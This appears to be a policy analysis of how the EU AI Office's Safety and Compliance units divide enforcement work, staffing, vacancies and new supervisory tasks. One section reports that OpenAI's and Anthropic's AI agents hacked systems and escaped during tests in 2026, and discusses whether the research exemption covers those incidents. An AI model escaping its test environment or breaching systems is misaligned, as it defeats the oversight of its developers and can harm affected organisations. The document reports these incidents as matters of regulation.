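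In the requests, providers of the most advanced models had to answer questions about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor the use of their models. Executive Vice-President Virkkunen listed these subjects in an October speech quoted by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. One security question was whether companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of. There were also many requests about copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, and the Commission asked how companies train their models.

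The Commission has not said that it divided the requests between the units by subject. The first group matches the Safety unit's expertise and the second matches the Compliance unit's, so each unit may have handled one group. But the Safety unit's notice does not limit its work on requests to safety, so it may have prepared all of them, perhaps with help from the Compliance unit's lawyers on copyright.

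The signatories had already heard about at least one of the subjects. The AI Office had explained the value of usage monitoring at the July Taskforce meeting, about five weeks before demanding information about it. This suggests that the people who advise companies work closely with those who write the requests, or are the same people.

Sending similar questions to many companies also lets the AI Office compare the answers and see which precautions are common in the industry. This makes it easier to recognise a company that has fallen behind.

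### OpenAI, Anthropic and the research exemption

The hacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI agents in the summer of 2026 are likely to be the first test of the later stages. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. According to a Euronews report summarised by Constantin, the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. This is the sequence the Commission had announced.

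People who spoke to Bloomberg said the Commission wanted more details about the breaches and had asked whether they had affected any organisations in the EU. They expected formal proceedings to open in December or January, Stanciuc reported on 6 December.

The main legal dispute is whether the AI Act applies to the two incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Because both incidents happened during tests, some lawyers argue that they are outside the Commission's authority. On 9 October, however, Virkkunen described the existing rules in general as adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

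Bloomberg's sources suggested that treating the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research could get around the exemption. Article 55 of the Act gives this some support, because it requires providers to assess systemic risks that may arise from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. A company that learns during development that its model will count as one with systemic risk must also tell the Commission, so some duties begin before release.

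The companies could reply that these duties apply only to models they intend to sell, or that not every failed experiment breaches a general duty to assess risks. Their case would be weaker if the models were already on the market during the tests, since the exemption covers only the period before release. OpenAI also notified the EU of its incident under the AI Act, according to Euractiv. That may make it more awkward for the company to argue that the Act is irrelevant, although it could have notified the EU only as a precaution.

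If the exemption applies, the Commission could still check whether the companies met their other duties. For example, it could ask whether an agent's escape during a test shows that the risk assessment for a related model already on sale was too optimistic. This seems safer than trying to punish the escape itself.

The case could also end without a fine. The companies could offer to isolate models better during tests, and the Commission could make that commitment binding. This would bring quicker results than years in court, but it would leave the scope of the research exemption unsettled.

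### Why a case needs both lawyers and engineers

Neither unit could easily handle this case alone, because most of the important questions have a technical and a legal part:

| Question | Technical part | Legal part |
|---|---|---|
| Does the research exemption apply? | Was the model under test the same as one already on sale, or a new one? | When does a model count as being on the market? |
| Was the risk assessment good enough? | Could the company have foreseen the escape with the best available tests? | What does the Act require for models still in development? |
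| Was the company negligent? | How did other developers isolate their agents at the time? | Does falling short of that amount to negligence under Article 101? |
| Were the company's answers complete? | Do the logs show everything the agent did? | Did the request clearly ask for the missing information? |

The answers in the two columns depend on each other. An engineer might find that a company had switched off a common safeguard, but the finding would be of limited use if the Commission had never asked about that safeguard in its request. A lawyer might define the infringement in a way that no available test could prove. It is better to discover such problems while drafting the first request than after sending the preliminary findings.

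At the AI Office, technology specialists and legal officers investigate together in case teams. According to the European Commission's joint call for both units, operations specialists keep track of contacts with providers and point out inconsistencies and missed deadlines. Paralegals organise the files and do a first review of the evidence. The lawyers need experience in EU digital, competition or product safety law, including practical work on compliance or investigations.

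Outside scientists can help with the technical part. According to the European Commission's page on the Scientific Panel, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 on incidents in which developers lost control of models. It also discussed how well people can monitor models, and recursive self-improvement (AI that improves itself).

The Commission has not said publicly who leads or belongs to any case team. A team on the OpenAI and Anthropic matter would probably include people from both units, with the Safety unit's staff examining the incidents and the Compliance unit's lawyers working on the exemption. But the Safety unit also prepares enforcement decisions, so it may have its own lawyers, and the two units could split the legal work.

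## Overlap, staffing and coordination problems

Because the two units work on the same cases, it is easy to confuse four different situations:

- Shared responsibility: the Commission deliberately gives both units a job and expects them to do it together.
- Overlap: each unit may do the same task, and no published rule explains who does which part.
- A gap: neither unit clearly has the task.
- Lack of capacity: a unit clearly has the task but too few people, or people with the wrong skills.

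Overlap, staffing and coordination problems call for different remedies. Hiring 50 more people, for example, would relieve a staff shortage but would not settle which unit leads an investigation.

### Shared work, overlaps and gaps

Shared responsibility is the easiest of the four to show. In its May 2025 notice, the European Commission (2025) described enforcing the rules on general-purpose models as a joint task of both units. They also recruit together, and under the Commission's joint call of July 2026, they share legal responsibility for applicants' personal data.

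The clearest overlap is in investigations. The European Commission (2025) wrote in a December 2025 job notice for a communications team leader that the Compliance unit "contributes to investigations and possible infringements" and "administers sanctions". This adds to the evidence from the 2024 announcement that the unit handles sanctions. But four months before the notice, the European Commission (2025) had described investigating possible violations as part of the Safety unit's work.

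The two descriptions are compatible if the Safety unit leads an investigation with legal advice from the Compliance unit, which takes over when a fine is likely. This is an inference from the word "contributes", and the Commission has not confirmed it. Even with this arrangement, the handover could be awkward, because a fine depends on the evidence from the investigation, and the lawyers who will have to defend the fine need a say in how their colleagues collect that evidence.

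The units also overlap on copyright, since either might check whether companies follow the Code's copyright chapter. According to the December 2025 notice, the Compliance unit develops the AI Office's approach to copyright with Directorate I, another part of DG CONNECT. A question about one company's web crawlers could therefore involve both units and Directorate I.

Gaps are harder to prove, because the Commission may have assigned a task internally without announcing it. For example, Politis reports that the AI Office has opened separate complaint channels for the public, for whistleblowers at AI companies and for businesses that build on other companies' models. It is not publicly clear which unit handles these complaints, though presumably one of the two does.

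The dispute over the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents concerns a possible gap in the law. If the research exemption covers the tests in which the agents escaped, neither unit can act on the escapes themselves, however the Commission divides the work.

### Arguments for and against a joint design

The main argument for sharing the work is that the two units together have about 70 people, too few for two complete enforcement teams with their own engineers, lawyers and case managers. Joint recruitment also lets the AI Office place people where it needs them most. Some of the specialists it wants, such as auditors who check AI models against legal requirements, would fit in either unit.

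The main argument against dividing the work this way is that it makes accountability unclear. If an investigation stalls, the Commission is legally responsible, but members of the European Parliament cannot easily tell whether the engineers, the lawyers or the cooperation between them caused the delay.

Companies may also have to deal with both units. The Safety unit discusses compliance directly with the leading providers, while the Compliance unit runs the AI Pact and the AI Act Service Desk and manages the Office's communication with industry. A provider could ask both about the same duty and get different answers. The Commission appears to have seen this risk. It is recruiting operations specialists who would sort messages from providers and coordinate the follow-up, but it plans to fill those posts only in 2027.

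Resources are a further concern because the Compliance unit helps the director manage the staff and budget that both units need. There is no public evidence that it has favoured itself, and the director presumably makes the final decisions.

On balance, the joint design seems sensible for an office of this size. The Commission could make the accountability problem much smaller by naming a lead unit for each case, without changing the law. It may already name one internally.

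### Unit heads and vacancies

The Safety unit had no permanent head for its first year and a half. Table.Media (2024), citing the news outlet Contexte, reported in June 2024 that Dragoș Tudorache would take the post, but he was never appointed. He had been one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators on the AI Act and had pushed for a European AI agency or office.

A few days after that report, Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024) identified Kilian Gross as head of the Compliance unit. The two positions were evidently head of the Safety unit and Lead Scientific Adviser. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, complained in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that both were still vacant more than 100 days after the Office was created. It pointed out that in a similar time the American AI safety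 institute had hired Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, to lead its safety work.

The Commission filled the post of Safety unit head in December 2025 by appointing Matthieu Delescluse. *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025) described him as having two decades of experience in digital policy, whereas the think tank had wanted a scientific leader. A scientist, Alessandro Abate, joined as Lead Scientific Adviser only in the summer of 2026.

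By then the Compliance unit had lost its own head. Gross had led the team that drafted the Commission's proposal for the AI Act and was also deputy director of the AI Office. According to MLex's *Kilian Gross named director for emerging digital technologies at EU Commission* (2025), the Commission announced in November 2025 that he would become a director elsewhere in DG CONNECT. EBRAINS's speaker profile *Kilian Gross* (2025) lists both of his AI Office posts as former ones. The Commission does not appear to have announced a successor, so it is not publicly clear who heads the Compliance unit now.

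The effect of these vacancies on the balance between the units can only be inferred. Until late 2025, the head of the Compliance unit was also deputy director of the Office, while the Safety unit presumably had an acting head with less authority. This probably helped the Compliance unit in any disagreement over posts or tasks, but the Safety unit's published role in enforcement grew during the same period, even though it had no permanent head.

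The vacancy may have mattered more for recruitment, since good candidates like to know who they will work for. The unit still attracted some strong people. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, from autumn 2025, mentions recruits from the University of Oxford, Google and the UK's AI Security Institute.

### How many people work there

Kroet (2024) reported that in May 2024 the Commission planned an AI Office of 140 people and still had to recruit about 80 of them. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act, said in *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024) that the office had about 85 staff by December, only about 30 of whom were specifically implementing the Act.

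More numbers appeared around the start of enforcement. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. Three days later, the Associated Press reported that the Office was growing by 38 people (McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). In October Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, cited a New York Times article that put the Safety unit at about 40. These figures do not all measure the same thing:

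| Date | People | What the number covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 140 | Planned size of the whole AI Office | Kroet |
| December 2024 | About 85 | Whole AI Office | Voss |
| December 2024 | About 30 | Staff specifically implementing the AI Act | Voss |
| Autumn 2025 | Over 125 | Whole AI Office | Transformer |
| 2026, before August | Over 140 | Whole AI Office | Agence Europe |
| 2026, before August | Over 40 | Safety unit (A3) | Agence Europe |
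| 28 July 2026 | 36 | The unit that evaluates models | Stan |
| Late July 2026 | 71 | Both units | Politis |
| 31 July 2026 | 38 | Additional people, unit not given | McNeil |
| September 2026 | About 40 | Safety unit (A3) | Uuk, citing the New York Times |
| During 2027 | About 40 | Planned contract posts, mainly in both units | European Commission |

The unit with 36 people is almost certainly the Safety unit, which the Commission had earlier said had over 40. Some people may have left since, or the lower number may exclude assistants or staff on loan from national governments. The Compliance unit had 35 people in July if the Safety unit had 36, or about 30 if the Safety unit had just over 40. The two units are therefore probably similar in size, although many of the Compliance unit's duties have nothing to do with general-purpose models.

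The 38 additional people are probably the same as the roughly 40 posts planned for 2027, because both numbers appeared in the same week. Adding them together would probably count the same posts twice. The Commission was still accepting applications until 8 September, and the posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget, although the Associated Press wrote that the 38 people "will begin monitoring AI companies", which sounds as if they were about to start work.

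The AI Office grew to the 140 staff the Commission had planned in 2024, but only about half work in the two units that enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The others work on areas such as research, robotics and AI in health.

### What the critics want and how the Commission replies

Voss wanted the two units to have more than 200 staff by the end of 2025. He took the number from the Commission's own promise of a 200-person team to enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. In July 2026 the two units had about a third of the staff he wanted. If the Commission fills all 40 posts and nobody leaves, they will have about 110.

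A report by the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models, according to Christoph. Voss proposed 200, but they would also have dealt with high-risk systems and the rest of the Compliance unit's duties. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a short article on a Czech website, reports that eight think tanks also asked for 160 in an open letter. The letter may well be part of the same campaign as the Pour Demain report.

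AI Founders predicts that 36 officials will enforce the Act only selectively, mostly in response to complaints. In the first months, the AI Office sent requests for information to more than 30 companies, which does not quite fit this prediction. But checking the answers takes much longer than sending the questions, so the prediction could still come true at the next stage.

Risto Uuk, who works on EU policy at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that the slow pace of hiring was "concerning". Some candidates had taken other jobs while waiting for an answer. (His employer is a donor to Transformer's publisher.) The article also gives other reasons why the Office struggles to recruit:

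- Recent vacancies offered salaries between $55,000 and $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn millions.
- Staff must be EU citizens, whereas the UK's institute can hire people of nearly all nationalities for many technical roles.
- The Commission feels political pressure to balance nationalities.

The last reason may be weaker than it sounds. In its notices, the Commission encourages applications from 15 underrepresented countries but also states that it recruits strictly on merit and reserves no posts for any nationality.

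The posts planned for 2027 start with one-year contracts, which the Commission can extend to a maximum of six years. An investigation that ends up in court could outlast the contracts of the people who started it.

According to Uuk, Voss widened his criticism in autumn 2026, arguing that the Commission's working methods are too slow for such a fast-changing technology and that enforcement of the Act is "not on the level" he would like. More staff would not necessarily solve these problems.

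The Commission gave its most direct reply on capacity earlier in 2026, after Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, asked whether the EU had the technical means to enforce its rules. His question followed revelations about Anthropic's Mythos model. Agence Europe reported that Executive Vice-President Virkkunen gave the current staff numbers and pointed to support from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. She added that companies would have to provide information and access once the enforcement powers took effect.

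This reply is partly fair, and headcounts also leave out the 60 experts on the Scientific Panel and the contractors who are building tests. But Parliament cannot judge how many people the Office needs from how many it has, and outside experts still need officials to instruct them and turn their findings into decisions.

None of these critics mentions a dispute between the Compliance unit and the Safety unit, and no such dispute appears to have become public. That is only weak evidence that the units work well together, because disagreements inside a Commission department rarely reach the press.

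### New tasks from the AI Omnibus

The AI Omnibus of 2026 gave the AI Office more to supervise. According to Politis, the Office, rather than national authorities, now oversees AI systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, and AI systems built into very large online platforms or search engines.

ChatGPT belongs in the first group because OpenAI makes both the chatbot and the models behind it. The Commission has also designated it as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act, so the Commission team that enforces that law is involved too. According to Uuk, Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface recommends that this team and the AI Office connect their risk assessments.

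The Commission has not publicly assigned the new supervision to either unit. The Compliance unit will probably do most of it, since it already works on high-risk systems, deals with national authorities and, according to the December 2025 notice, manages the implementation of the Act's bans. Some of this work is already urgent because, since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

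The Safety unit will probably be involved when the fault lies in the model. If someone uses a chatbot to plan a cyberattack, the developer may have trained the model badly or left out a filter that should have blocked the answer. Investigators may not know which until they have tested both the model and the finished system, so the Omnibus is likely to increase the overlap between the units. The joint call already covers technology specialists who can evaluate both.

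The planned posts may not cover the extra work. In November 2025 the AI Office wanted 53 more people for its new enforcement tasks and for a regulatory sandbox, where companies can try out AI systems under supervision (Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*). Only about 40 posts are planned for 2027, and they are meant to strengthen enforcement of the whole AI Act. Unless the Office has already hired some of the 53, the new tasks could occupy all of the new staff, leaving none to supervise general-purpose models.
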